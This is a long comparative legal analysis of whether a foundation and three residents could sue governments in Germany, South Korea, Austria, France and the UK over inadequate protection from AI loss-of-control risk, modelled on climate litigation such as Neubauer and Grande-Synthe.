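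The July 2024 amendment to the Federal Climate Protection Act removed the binding sector targets and emergency programmes that Parliament had created. The Federal Administrative Court then suspended an appeal over an emergency programme until the Federal Constitutional Court had ruled on one of the 2024 complaints (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *Antrag auf Beschluss eines Sofortprogramms gemäß Bundes-Klimaschutzgesetz*, 2025).

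Unlike climate law, no German statute on AI lets an association sue the state because its policy is too weak, sets a maximum level of risk, or obliges the government to adopt a programme when models exceed that level. The AI Act allows consumer bodies to bring collective suits over breaches of its rules, but only against companies. A German legislature that wanted to make AI policy enforceable could fairly easily copy climate law by setting a target and a deadline and giving associations a right to sue. Until it does, an AI group in an administrative court can rely on little except constitutional rights, and an association has hardly any relevant ones.

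### The test claim as a complete omission

The foundation would not have standing. A legal person has fundamental rights only where the nature of the right permits, which rules out the right to life. The foundation could pay for the lawyers and coordinate the complaint, as the GFF does, but the three residents would have to be the complainants.

Complainants would rely on Article 2(2) of the Basic Law. They cannot base a constitutional complaint directly on the ECHR, although the court takes the convention into account when it interprets German rights. They would allege that the legislature has passed no law to protect them from loss of control of AI, so the one-year filing limit would not apply.

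The residents would have a good chance of showing that the omission affects them. In *Neubauer*, the court rejected the objection that everyone else faces the same danger, which would be a serious obstacle in many other courts. A present effect would be harder to show, but the court's reasoning about irreversibility applies well to loss of control, since people who lose control of an AI system may be unable to regain it. The government would object that warming had already begun when the court ruled in 2021, whereas the AI catastrophe has not. That objection should fail here only because the test claim takes the risk as proved.

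The AI Act makes the word "complete" the weak point. The claimants could reply that an EU regulation is not an act of the German legislature, but a court that asks whether people have protection is unlikely to care which parliament provided it. They would do better to define the gap narrowly, as the triage complainants did, by arguing that no law protects them during the research and testing that the AI Act exempts, or that the Act gives Germany no plan for an AI emergency.

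To avoid the mistake in the software case, the complaint would next have to go through the AI Act, cybersecurity law, civil protection law and the powers of the police and intelligence services, and explain why together they do not protect the residents. It would also have to discuss the AI Act's rules on national restrictions, since Germany cannot have a duty to pass a law that EU law forbids. Emergency planning is the safer subject here, because member states remain largely responsible for their own civil protection.

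To satisfy subsidiarity, the residents should first ask the competent ministry for protection and then seek a declaration from an administrative court. They would probably lose for lack of an enforceable individual right. This would take time and money, but a chamber could then hardly say that they had skipped a remedy, and the judgment might clarify the existing law. If the legal position is already clear and no administrative court could help, they could go straight to the Federal Constitutional Court, as the triage complainants did.

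Complainants in an AI risk case would have to reword the order they want, because the Federal Constitutional Court warns in its *Information sheet* that complainants cannot, in principle, demand a specific action from the legislature. The court can still declare that the legislature has violated its duty and tell it to act, with or without a deadline.

With these changes, the complaint would have a real chance of admission, though a chamber could still refuse it without explanation. The triage ruling shows that the court will hear a case about a missing law. In the software ruling, the judges also accepted that the state can have a duty to act on a diffuse technological danger.

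### The test claim as an attack on the implementing law

The alternative is to challenge the German statute implementing the AI Act. The cabinet approved a bill in February 2026. Its main purpose is to name the authorities that will supervise AI in Germany, above all the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications and energy. The claimants could file a complaint only after parliament had passed the law, and would have one year from its entry into force to do so.

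A challenge to the implementing law would only superficially resemble the *Neubauer* complainants' challenge to the Climate Change Act. That Act allowed specific quantities of greenhouse gas emissions, whereas the implementing law does not authorise anyone to train or release a frontier AI model. The residents would struggle to show that the law affects them directly, because their danger does not come from the choice of the Federal Network Agency over another authority.

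EU law causes a further problem. In *Neubauer* the court could apply the Basic Law because the EU's climate rules did not fully determine the German Act. The AI Act leaves Germany some choice about how to organise supervision, but the Act itself sets the duties for frontier AI, and the European Commission enforces them. If the claimants object to those duties, they are challenging the EU regulation, even if their complaint names a German statute. The court could examine the matter under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but it would have to ask the EU's Court of Justice before treating the regulation as invalid.

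The claimants could instead argue that the German law is deficient because it gives the authorities too little money, expertise or power to act in an emergency. These, at least, are German decisions. But the claimants would need to show that the deficiency makes protection completely inadequate, and a judge would probably answer that parliament can hire more staff without a ruling from the Constitutional Court.

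The complaint about a narrow omission is therefore the better of the two, even though German lawyers usually prefer to challenge a statute. Parliament could still undermine it by passing a short act on AI emergencies while the complaint was pending. The residents would then have to redirect their complaint at the new act, as the 2018 climate complainants did, but the act might not contain anything as useful to them as the annual emission figures were to the climate complainants.

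## Constitutional complaints in South Korea and Austria

South Korea and Austria, like Germany, let individuals challenge a statute in a constitutional court. Children in both countries have used this right to argue that a climate law did too little. The Korean court told parliament to improve the law. The Austrian court refused to hear the case because it can delete words from a statute but cannot demand new ones.

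### The Korean complaint and its deadlines

Under Article 68(1) of South Korea's Constitutional Court Act, anyone may complain that public authority has violated their constitutional rights by acting or by failing to act. The rules on who counts as affected and on using other remedies first are much like Germany's. Three justices screen each complaint and can reject it only if it is inadmissible, whereas a German chamber can also refuse one it considers unimportant. Six of the court's nine justices must agree to uphold a complaint.

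The court must receive a complaint within 90 days of the complainant learning of the violation and within one year of the violation itself. If a statute affects people as soon as it takes effect, the one-year period starts on that day. Someone who learns of the violation from the news at that time therefore has about three months to file.

The court applies different rules to a missing law and an inadequate one. If parliament has passed no law on the matter, complainants can challenge the inaction itself, with no deadline while it lasts. But they must show that the constitution expressly requires parliament to legislate, or that it clearly gives particular people a right that the state must act to protect. Few complainants have managed this. The first succeeded in 1994, when the court held that parliament had wrongly failed to provide compensation for shareholders in private railways that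 the American military government took over in 1946.

If the omission is partial, complainants must challenge the statute and meet the deadlines. In 2019, South Korea's Constitutional Court upheld a complaint about the election law, which let candidates campaign through loudspeakers but set no noise limit. The court held that the lack of a limit failed to protect the constitutional right to a healthy environment, and gave parliament two years to correct it. The complainant did not have to point to a constitutional clause requiring a law on loudspeakers.

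### The climate decision of August 2024

The climate case combined four complaints. Members of a youth environmental group, aged 13 to 19, filed the first in March 2020, and a second followed in October 2021. In June 2022, children aged ten or younger and a fetus, who was born that October, filed the third. In July 2023, 51 activists and citizens filed the fourth, which challenged the government's climate plan, according to a memo published by Climate Policy Radar. JURIST's *South Korea’s Constitutional Court mandates concrete carbon-reduction targets through 2049* puts the total at 255 complainants. The third complaint came 80 days after the challenged rules took effect and the fourth 86 days after the government adopted its plan, both just within the 90-day limit.

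The complainants mainly challenged Article 8(1) of the Carbon Neutrality Framework Act, which required emissions to be cut by at least 35% from 2018 levels by 2030. A presidential decree raised the figure to 40%. The Act also set a goal of carbon neutrality by 2050, but gave no figures for 2031 to 2049 and left the government to set new targets every five years.

On 29 August 2024, the Constitutional Court of Korea (2024) held that this gap violated the complainants' right to a healthy environment. It reasoned that people can turn to it when "the absence or significant insufficiency of legislation" infringes that right. The state must take at least minimum measures that are appropriate and effective, and the judges assess these against scientific facts and international standards. A law that set no figures for 19 years failed this test because each government could postpone cuts and leave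 an excessive burden to later generations. The judges also held that parliament itself had to set at least rough figures, since cutting emissions restricts so many people's rights.

The court did not require the children to show that climate change threatened them more than other people. It also let them bypass the administrative courts, because it thought people could hardly challenge an inadequate target there. It said it had to review this kind of law more strictly because future generations have so little say in politics. The judges quoted a twelve-year-old complainant, Han Je-ah, who had told them that children cannot vote and that joining the case was the only thing she could do.

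Most of the other claims failed. The court declined to rule on an earlier climate law and its decrees, which were no longer in force. It also rejected the complaint about the plan's spending figures, because a budget binds only the state. The judges were willing to say that figures were missing, but they found no agreed method for calculating South Korea's fair share of global cuts, so they would not call the 2030 target of 40% too low. The Dutch Supreme Court had faced a similar difficulty in *Urgenda* and relied on a range from a scientific report.

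One claim fell one vote short, with five justices objecting to how the government calculated its planned emissions cut, The Asia Business Daily reported. The government had counted total emissions for 2018 but net emissions for 2030, after subtracting what forests and other sinks absorb, which made the cut look larger than it was.

The court declared Article 8(1) incompatible with the constitution but left it in force, because annulling it immediately would also have removed the 2030 target. It gave parliament until 28 February 2026 to amend the article. Parliament missed the deadline, partly because of political instability and elections, according to International IDEA's *Do-Hyun Kim et al v South Korea (Constitutional Court, 2024)*. Financial News (2026) reports that the parties disagreed about the figures until July, when they settled on ranges. The amended Act, promulgated on 8 September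 2026, six months after the deadline, requires cuts of 53–61% by 2035, 69–80% by 2040 and 84–90% by 2045. According to Enerdata's *South Korea legally binds its climate targets for 2035-2045 period* (2026), the lower end of each range will guide policy, but only the upper end matches the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees.

### What the AI Basic Act requires of frontier models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 contains its safety duties for what the Act calls high-performance AI. According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a model in this category must have been trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. It must also be state of the art and capable of widespread, significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

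The developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and monitor and respond to safety incidents. Under the ministry's non-binding guidelines, loss of control counts as an incident, and developers should report incidents within 24 hours.

These duties may have applied to nobody at first. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that in January the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. The ministry can fine only companies that ignore an order to correct a violation, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The ministry has also put off most investigations and fines for at least a year. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes an exception to this delay for serious harm, such as loss of life. The Act does not require developers to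 get approval before training or releasing a model, and it does not cover defence or national security.

Some politicians already want to change the AI Basic Act. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One of them, from the opposition politician Kim Seong-won, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the Act has no adequate safety regime for such models. 이 (2026) reports in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* that a working group began drafting amendments in September. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that the national AI strategy council decided in November to amend existing laws before writing new ones, except on defence, which will get its own legislation.

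### The test claim in Seoul

As in Germany, only the three residents could rely on the right to life. In 2008, South Korea's Constitutional Court rejected a political party's complaint about the import rules for American beef because a party cannot rely on that right. The court did hear consumers who feared mad cow disease, even though anyone who ate beef faced the same danger, but they lost because the judges did not find the protective measures clearly inadequate. That ruling should help the residents get a hearing over a risk they share with everybody, though they could still lose under the same lenient test.

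The residents would have to plead a partial omission, because parliament has legislated on frontier AI and they could not plausibly claim it had done nothing. Even without the Act, a complaint about a complete omission would probably have failed, because the constitution does not expressly require a law on AI. Under Article 34(6), the state shall endeavour to prevent disasters and protect citizens from them. The court cited this article in the climate case, but the article is probably too general to oblige parliament to pass a particular law. The Act makes the residents' case easier, even if it is weak, because they can use Article 34(6) and the right to life as standards for judging an existing text.

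The residents' best argument concerns the computing threshold, which Article 32 leaves entirely to a presidential decree. In the climate case, the judges let a decree set the exact target for 2030 because parliament had set a minimum of 35%. They found a violation for the later years because parliament had set no target for them. The residents could argue that parliament has likewise failed to decide which AI models are dangerous enough to regulate. The government would reply that a computing threshold is a technical detail that needs frequent updating. Even if the residents won this point, parliament could write the existing threshold into the Act.

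The residents could also argue that a safety duty that applies to no model protects nobody. This argument would be strong if no model met the criteria, which was the government's view in January. Developers have since released more capable models, so the residents would need to check whether any of them now does. If one does, the argument becomes a complaint that the threshold is too high or the fines too low, which resembles the failed challenge to the 2030 climate target.

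The climate complainants were also helped by their statute's goal of carbon neutrality by 2050, which made the missing steps easy to see. The AI Basic Act has no equivalent goal. Its first article, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), aims both to protect human rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness, and a judge cannot measure progress towards either. But South Korea's parliament can pass whatever AI rules it likes, while a European government can argue that EU law prevents it from doing so.

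The residents may already be too late to file. The 90-day limit ended on about 22 April 2026 for anyone who knew about the Act when it took effect. The one-year limit expires in late January 2027, so a person who learned the relevant facts only this autumn could still file, but campaigners who have followed AI policy for years could hardly claim to have learned them so recently. By early December 2026 there was no public report of a constitutional complaint alleging that the Act protects people too little.

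The planned amendments could give the residents another chance to file. If parliament changes the substance of Article 32, a new filing period should begin when the revised version takes effect. It would be sensible to prepare the complaint now and file it within 90 days of that date. If the amendment changes only the wording, the court would probably count the filing period from January 2026.

### Austria's power to delete

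In Austria, a person can ask the Constitutional Court to annul a statute that directly interferes with their legal position, if they have no other reasonable way to challenge it. This individual application, made under Article 140 of the Federal Constitutional Law, has no deadline. The ECHR has constitutional rank in Austria, so applicants can rely directly on its Article 2, unlike complainants in Germany.

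Direct interference is difficult to show when a statute regulates somebody else. In 2020 the court refused to hear a complaint by about 8,000 people against tax exemptions for air travel. The applicants travelled by train, and the court held that tax rules for airlines did not affect their legal position. The three residents would face the same problem if they challenged a law about AI companies and regulators.

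The court's limited powers are a further obstacle. It can annul a statute in whole or part, and delay the annulment for up to eighteen months so that parliament can pass a replacement, but it cannot order parliament to legislate. Applicants must specify exactly which words they want removed, and removing them must not give the remaining text a meaning that parliament could never have intended.

A court can sometimes extend a right by deleting words from a law. In 2017 Austria's Constitutional Court struck from the Civil Code the requirement that spouses be of different sexes, which opened marriage to same-sex couples from 2019. This worked because the deleted words excluded people from something the law already provided.

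In February 2023, twelve children and teenagers asked Austria's Constitutional Court to delete selected phrases from the Climate Protection Act of 2011 so that the remaining text would impose stricter duties. The Act's emission limits had run out in 2020, and parliament had not replaced them. The applicants relied on a constitutional law on children's rights. On 27 June 2023 the court declared the application inadmissible because the deletions would give the Act a completely different meaning, and creating such a law was parliament's job. The court did not decide whether the Act violated the children's rights. The defect was similar to the one in South Korea, where parliament had also failed to set figures for the years ahead, but the Korean court could require parliament to set them.

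The test claim would probably fail at the same point. The residents want rules that do not exist, and the court could not create them by deleting parts of an Austrian statute. It cannot annul the EU's AI Act, and removing provisions from an Austrian law on AI supervision would leave people with less protection. A weak statute therefore helps claimants only if the court can require parliament to strengthen it, or if the weakness lies in words that the court can remove. For example, if an Austrian statute imposed useful safety duties but exempted the security services, the residents might have a case for striking out the exemption, although they would still have to show that it directly interfered with their own legal position.

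## Grande-Synthe and the French administrative courts

Claimants in the French administrative courts can create the decision they challenge by writing to the government and asking it to act. If the government refuses, a court can annul the refusal, and the law normally treats two months without a reply as a refusal. A constitutional court, by contrast, needs a statute to review, or at least a constitutional duty to pass one. Grande-Synthe, a coastal town near Dunkirk, used the administrative route against France's climate policy and obtained two court orders.

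### Annulling a refusal and proving a fault

A claimant challenges a refusal through an action for excess of power, in which the court decides only whether the refusal is lawful. The claimant does not need a lawyer and normally has two months from the refusal to file. A case about a national decree goes straight to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, and there is no appeal.

The court can also order the government to do what it wrongly refused to do. The Conseil d'État explained in *Commune de Grande-Synthe et autre* (2020) that the practical value of annulling a refusal lies in the duty to act that follows. It therefore rules on the law and facts as they stand on the day of the decision. This would help AI claimants, who could rely on incidents that happened after they sued. But the government could also improve its position by issuing a decree while the case was pending.

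In a full-jurisdiction action, the claimant alleges that the state's fault caused harm and asks for reparation. The court can award money and order the state to repair the harm or stop causing it. The claimant needs a lawyer and must first send the state a claim for compensation. The case starts in a lower court, so appeals can add years.

### Why the town got in and its mayor did not

On 19 November 2018 the town of Grande-Synthe and its mayor, Damien Carême, wrote to the president, the prime minister and the environment minister. They asked for all useful measures to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions, for immediate steps to adapt to climate change, and for laws and decrees that would make the climate a priority. None of the three answered within two months, so they sued in January 2019.

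In its ruling of 19 November 2020, the Conseil d'État held that Grande-Synthe had a sufficiently direct interest of its own to sue. An official observatory rated the Dunkirk area's exposure to climate risks as very high, and the town faced floods, water shortages and drought damage to its buildings. The full effects might not arrive until 2030 or 2040, but the judges considered them inevitable unless the state acted quickly. The minister objected that climate change affects many towns, but the court held that this did not matter.

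Carême had also sued personally, arguing that he was a citizen and that floods might reach the area around his home by 2040. The court held that neither reason gave him standing. Notre Affaire à Tous (2021), a French association that brings environmental cases, notes that settled case law already denied standing to people who sue only as citizens. Carême then took his complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, where he also lost.

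Four campaign organisations, Paris and Grenoble joined the case as interveners, meaning they supported the town's claim without bringing their own. The court admitted the organisations because their stated purposes included fighting human damage to the environment.

### Two orders and a closed case

The judges relied on French and EU targets because the Paris Agreement needs further legislation before individuals can invoke it directly. A French statute set a target of cutting emissions by 40% between 1990 and 2030, an EU regulation set another target, and a decree laid down five-year carbon budgets. France had exceeded its first budget and then loosened the second, which postponed most of the emissions cuts. In the 2020 ruling, the court gave the government three months to show that its refusal to do more was compatible with the targets.

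The government came close to admitting that its existing measures could not cut emissions by 40% by 2030, since it said that even with a bill then before parliament they would achieve only about 38%. On 1 July 2021, in *Commune de Grande-Synthe et autre* (2021), the Conseil d'État annulled the refusal and ordered the prime minister to take all useful measures by 31 March 2022, without specifying which. It did not examine the town's other arguments, because the targets were enough to decide the case. IDDRI, a French think tank on sustainable development, considered the climate statutes more innovative than the court's first ruling, because the statutes had turned the Paris goals into national targets with a path and dates.

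In May 2023 the Conseil d'État accepted that the government had done more, but still found no sufficiently credible guarantee that France would make its planned emissions cuts on schedule. It ordered further measures by 30 June 2024 but refused to impose a financial penalty. Three of the associations later asked for €75 million for every six months of further delay.

On 24 October 2025, the Conseil d'État closed the case in *Commune de Grande-Synthe et autre* (2025). France had kept within its second carbon budget, and the government projected that measures adopted by the end of 2023 would cut emissions by 39.5% by 2030, without counting later measures. The judges concluded that the targets were "reasonably attainable" and that the state had fully carried out the earlier orders.

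By then the EU had raised France's target from 37% to 47.5% below 2005 levels. The court did not apply the new target because it was only checking compliance with its 2021 ruling, and the EU had adopted the target after that ruling. Notre Affaire à Tous' *Nos dernières actualités* criticises the court for using an obsolete target, and cites a forecast that emissions would fall by only 0.8% in 2025. The court's approach is legally orthodox, but it would be a serious problem for AI claimants. A state could fully comply in 2030 with an order based on the rules of 2026 without protecting anyone from the models of 2030. The claimants would have to send a new request and start again, as Notre Affaire à Tous (2025) did on climate policy in an application of December 2025, this time with the association itself as claimant.

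### The Affaire du Siècle

In 2019, four associations that campaign on climate change (Notre Affaire à Tous, Greenpeace France, Oxfam France and the Fondation pour la Nature et l'Homme) filed a full-jurisdiction action in the Paris administrative court. They called it the Affaire du Siècle ("case of the century"), and more than two million people signed a petition in support.

The associations relied on rules that parliament added to the Civil Code in 2016, which require anyone responsible for ecological damage to repair it. Ecological damage means significant harm to ecosystems or to the collective benefits people draw from the environment, so a claimant does not have to show that any particular person was injured. The Code lets environmental associations sue, and a judge can order reasonable measures to prevent damage as well as repair it.

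On 3 February 2021 the Paris court held that these rules apply to the state, and that France had contributed to ecological damage by exceeding its first carbon budget. It awarded each association one euro for the harm to the cause it defends. The associations had also complained that France missed its targets for renewable energy and energy efficiency, but the judges did not think those failures had directly caused the damage. On 14 October 2021 the court ordered the state to make up, by the end of 2022, for the roughly 15 million tonnes of excess emissions that later reductions had not offset.

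In 2023 the associations returned to court and asked for a €1.1 billion penalty for the state's delay. The court refused that December, finding that the state had repaired the damage, although late, and the associations said they would challenge the decision. French courts do sometimes make the state pay. In a long-running air pollution case, penalties had reached a total of €40 million by November 2023, according to a conference programme from Université Paris Dauphine - PSL.

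Both climate cases depended on emissions targets that the French state had set for itself or accepted from the EU. In Grande-Synthe, the court found the government's refusal to take further measures unlawful because France was not on track to meet its targets. In the Affaire du Siècle, the court used the first carbon budget to establish the state's fault and to measure the damage it had to repair.

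### Justice pour le Vivant: how the state assesses a technology

In a third case, the claimants won without a target to rely on. Notre Affaire à Tous and four other associations sued the state over pesticides in January 2022, in a campaign called Justice pour le Vivant ("justice for living things"). They complained about both the amount of pesticide French farmers use and the way ANSES, the national agency for food, environmental and occupational health, assesses products before authorising their sale. The second complaint is the closest French parallel to a complaint about how a state evaluates AI models.

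In June 2023 the Paris administrative court ordered the state to bring pesticide use back in line with its reduction plans and to protect groundwater. According to Notre Affaire à Tous (2025), the court also saw flaws in the assessments but did not order the state to reform them.

On 3 September 2025 the Paris administrative court of appeal reached almost the opposite result (CAA de Paris, 2025). It annulled the orders because the lower court had made a procedural error, and decided those points afresh. It held that the reduction plans were not binding, because one target was in a statute that only set general objectives and parliament had not meant to make the government's action plans enforceable. The state was therefore not at fault for missing its target of halving pesticide use. The court also found no proven fault over groundwater.

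But the state had committed a fault in its assessments. EU law requires member states to assess pesticides in the light of current scientific knowledge, and ANSES did not do so systematically. For bees, for example, ANSES considered a 2013 guidance document the best method available but only recommended that companies use it, because the European Commission had never adopted it. The Commission's adopted guidance dated from 2002. The judges accepted that pesticide damage has many causes, but found it enough that poor assessments had led ANSES to approve some products wrongly or with too few restrictions, which made the damage worse.

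The court gave the state six months to produce a timetable and 24 months to assess pesticides according to the latest science and, where necessary, re-examine existing authorisations. It was unclear in early December 2026 whether the state or the manufacturers' association, Phyteis, had appealed to the Conseil d'État, but an appeal would not in itself suspend the order. A farming bill that Parliament passed in July 2026 would require ANSES to work with applicants during an assessment and, in some cases, to base its decision on another member state's conclusions. In Notre Affaire à Tous' *Contribution extérieure Saisines n°2026-914 DC* (2026), several associations asked the Constitutional Council to strike down these provisions before they became law.

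In the appeal ruling, the judges dismissed the associations' argument that French legislation on pesticide assessment was inadequate, because the EU regulation fully harmonises the subject and France cannot add rules of its own. They would examine only how a French agency applied the EU rules. A government could use the same argument against AI claimants, at least on matters that the EU's AI Act harmonises. France also has no counterpart to ANSES for frontier AI. INESIA, the institute for AI evaluation and security that it created in 2025, does not license models.

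### Bills and public policy

Grande-Synthe had also asked the government to propose climate legislation. In 2020, the Conseil d'État refused to consider that request. It held that the executive's decision whether to put a bill before parliament concerns relations between constitutional bodies, over which administrative courts have no jurisdiction. British courts apply a comparable rule, as the next section explains.

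Nobody can ask the Constitutional Council to order a new law. The council reviews bills that parliament has passed, if politicians such as the president or sixty members of either house refer them, and existing statutes that matter in a pending case. Associations can send it written observations, as they did on the farming bill.

A second limit, less precise and probably more important, is that a court may not redefine public policy in the government's place. Amnesty International and other groups had brought a class action over police identity checks that target people because of their appearance. On 11 October 2023 the Conseil d'État found that such discriminatory checks were not isolated incidents and that the state had a duty to prevent them, but it rejected the claim. The groups had asked for measures including stricter legal conditions for checks, a written record of each one and a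 new complaints system. The judges saw this as a request to redefine public policy on identity checks.

On the same day, the Conseil d'État ruled in favour of the Ligue des droits de l'homme, a human rights association, in another case about the police. A regulation already required officers to wear an identification number, but many did not, and the number was too small to read easily. The court gave the interior minister twelve months to enforce the rule and enlarge the number. The two cases differ partly in degree. The Conseil d'État will order the government to perform a specific duty, even if this takes some effort, but it will not design a programme to meet a general duty.

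Critics find it hard to accept that a court can recognise widespread discrimination and then order nothing. The distinction also looks hard to maintain alongside Grande-Synthe, where the judges ordered "all useful measures" across the whole economy. The climate targets probably explain the different treatment. Parliament had already decided how far emissions must fall, so the judges could require that result without choosing a policy.

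### The test claim as a challenge to a refusal

The foundation could bring the test claim as an action for excess of power. It would write to the prime minister, wait for a refusal or two months' silence, then go to the Conseil d'État. Its articles should mention protecting people from dangerous AI, because an organisation can challenge a decision that affects the interests it exists to defend. The three residents would probably fail as Carême did, since they would be relying on a danger they share with everyone in France.

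The foundation would have to limit its letter to measures the government can take without parliament. Article 34 of the constitution lists the subjects that require a statute, including civil liberties, crimes and the basic principles of property and commercial law. Article 37 leaves everything else to the government. A full licensing system for private AI developers with criminal penalties would need a statute, and a power to enter and shut down data centres probably would too. The court would not hear a complaint that the government had failed to propose such a statute.

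The government could use decrees or ordinary instructions to adopt an emergency plan for an AI system that escapes human control, tell ministries how to report incidents, and direct INESIA to test frontier models that their developers make available. It could also set safety conditions for anyone who trains a model on the state's supercomputers. None of these measures would restrict what private companies do with their own equipment, so EU law would be less of an obstacle.

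The foundation might get slightly further with *Labonne* (1919), in which the Conseil d'État upheld the driving licence, which the government had introduced by decree in 1899 without statutory authority. The court held that the head of the executive can take nationwide measures to protect public safety, a power that now belongs to the prime minister. The foundation could argue that dangerous AI experiments also need a rule of this kind. The rule would affect at least one significant developer, Mistral AI, which is based in France. But a decree could not contradict the AI Act, and judges might be unwilling to accept such a general power as the basis for detailed regulation of a whole industry.

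The foundation would also need a reason why the refusal is unlawful, and the right to life in Article 2 of the ECHR could be one. French courts apply the ECHR directly and give it priority over statutes, whereas the Paris Agreement was not directly applicable in Grande-Synthe. The Conseil d'État has also used the right to life in emergency proceedings. In March 2020, a union of young doctors asked for a stricter pandemic lockdown. The judge refused to order a total lockdown but gave the government 48 hours to clarify one exemption, reconsider another and assess the risk of open-air markets.

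French law has its own standard for failures to use safety powers. Under *Doublet* (1959), a case about a mayor's failure to regulate camping, refusing to take a safety measure is unlawful if a particularly dangerous situation creates a grave peril and the measure is indispensable to end it. The test claim assumes that the risk is proved, which would help show that the peril is grave. The government would still argue that no particular measure is indispensable, because several might work.

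The right to life can therefore replace the climate targets as a ground for a hearing, but not as a measure of what the state must do. Article 2 sets no level of acceptable AI risk and no deadline for reaching it. If the foundation asked for "adequate binding rules", as in the test claim, the government would cite the Amnesty ruling and would probably win. The foundation would do better to ask for a few specific measures, such as an emergency plan, and explain why the state cannot protect life without each of them. The Conseil d'État would very probably hear such a case and might order the plan, which would be useful but much less than the foundation wanted.

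A claim over AI risk could also gain from the proceedings. In 2020 the Conseil d'État made the government explain how its refusal fitted with its targets, and the government lost the case because of its explanation. The judges could ask what France would do if an AI system escaped control, although without a target they would have less to compare the answer with.

### The test claim as an action for fault

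The ecological-damage rules would not help the foundation in a full-jurisdiction action. They protect ecosystems and the benefits people get from them, but loss of control over AI threatens people's lives in ways that need not involve the environment. A suit over data centres' use of water or electricity might qualify, but it would not address loss of control. The precautionary principle in France's Charter for the Environment also covers only environmental damage.

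Under the ordinary rules on state liability, a failure to regulate a dangerous technology can be a fault. In 2004 the Conseil d'État held the state liable for failing to protect workers from asbestos. It reasoned that the authorities responsible for preventing occupational risks must stay informed of the dangers and take the measures best suited to limiting them. AI claimants would like to extend this duty to AI. But the asbestos claims came from the families of workers who had already fallen ill and died. Liability requires direct and certain harm, which a future catastrophe, even a likely one, has not yet caused. Claimants can use the right to life to establish the state's duty, but they must still show this harm.

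The residents could claim compensation for anxiety, which French administrative courts have awarded to state shipyard workers exposed for years to asbestos, a known carcinogen. But the residents could show only that they live in France and worry about AI, which would probably not be enough.

The foundation has a slightly better option, which is to claim symbolic damages of one euro. In the pesticide case, the appeal court awarded each association this amount because the state's fault had harmed the interests that association defends. The associations used their reports, petitions and campaigns to prove that the harm was personal to them, and an AI foundation with a similar record could do the same. The claim matters because the Conseil d'État said in a 2022 opinion that a claimant in an ordinary liability case can ask for an order to end a continuing fault only if it also claims damages.

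This argument might get the foundation a hearing, though no court appears to have accepted it for a danger that has not yet caused harm. A claim based on it would also take longer than challenging a refusal. The foundation would still face the objection that defeated Amnesty, because a court could find the state at fault and award the euro but decide that it cannot order a national policy on AI.

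## Judicial review in the United Kingdom and Ireland

In France, a foundation can take a minister's refusal straight to the Conseil d'État, but in the United Kingdom and Ireland it would need a judge's permission to apply to the High Court for judicial review. The foundation could win only by showing that the government had broken the law, so the outcome would depend heavily on what parliament had already required the government to do.

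### Permission, deadlines and grounds

In England and Wales, a claimant needs a judge's permission to bring a judicial review. The claim must be arguable and have a realistic prospect of success. The judge usually decides by reading the papers, and a claimant who is refused can try again at a short hearing, and then in the Court of Appeal. Ireland has a similar requirement, called leave. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own courts, but broadly similar rules.

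Claimants must file promptly, and at the latest within three months of the events they complain about. The limit for planning decisions is six weeks. Estates Gazette reports that in 2020 a court refused permission for a challenge to HS2, a high-speed railway, partly because the claimant had filed six weeks and three days after the decision. Ireland's normal limit is also three months. A claimant who objects to inaction can write to the minister asking for action and challenge a refusal, although a judge may object if the letter merely reopens an old decision.

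The two main grounds are illegality and irrationality. A decision is illegal if the minister misunderstood or exceeded a legal power, or failed to perform a duty. It is irrational if no reasonable minister could have made it, or if its reasoning has a serious gap. Judges insist that neither ground lets them decide whether a policy is good. In the HS2 case (2020), the Court of Appeal judges said that their task had "nothing at all to do with the merits" of the railway.

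Standing is easy to obtain on these grounds. A claimant needs a "sufficient interest", and in 1994 the High Court accepted that a campaign group had one when it challenged British aid for a dam in Malaysia. But in 2022 the court held that having very broad stated aims did not give the Good Law Project, which brings cases on many subjects, standing to challenge certain public appointments. An AI foundation with a specific purpose and a record of work on the subject should have little difficulty.

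### What the Human Rights Act leaves out

Standing is much harder to obtain for a claim based on the ECHR, which British courts apply through the Human Rights Act 1998. Section 6 makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with ECHR rights. Under section 6(6), an "act" includes a failure to act, so claimants can rely on positive obligations against a ministry. But the same subsection excludes a failure to put a proposal for legislation before Parliament or to make primary legislation (Acts of Parliament). Parliament does not count as a public authority.

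Claimants cannot avoid this exclusion through ordinary judicial review. In 2008, Stuart Wheeler sued the government for not holding a referendum on the EU's Lisbon Treaty. The High Court said that ordering ministers to introduce a bill would interfere with Parliament's role.

The exclusion has less effect on regulations that ministers can make under an existing Act. Section 6(6) does not mention a failure to make such regulations, though the government could argue that draft regulations needing Parliament's approval are also a "proposal for legislation".

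A court can also declare that an Act is incompatible with the ECHR. The Act stays in force, and Parliament may ignore the declaration. In 2018 the Supreme Court made such a declaration about the Civil Partnership Act, which excluded different-sex couples. The power helps with a partial omission like that one, but if there is no Act on the subject, judges have nothing to declare incompatible.

Under section 7 of the Human Rights Act 1998, only a victim of the unlawful act, as the Strasbourg court defines the term, may rely on ECHR rights. A British foundation therefore cannot invoke the right to life on behalf of other people, as a Dutch foundation can.

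### Plan B Earth v Prime Minister

The closest British precedent for the test claim is a 2021 climate case in which the campaign group Plan B Earth, its director Tim Crosland and three young people challenged the government's climate policy as a whole. They sought a declaration that it violated their rights and an order requiring the government to put an adequate legal framework in place.

Crosland avoided the *Osman* test by relying on another duty under Article 2. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to have a framework that effectively deters threats to life, and a claimant can invoke this duty without showing a real and immediate risk to an identified person. AI claimants would probably make the same argument.

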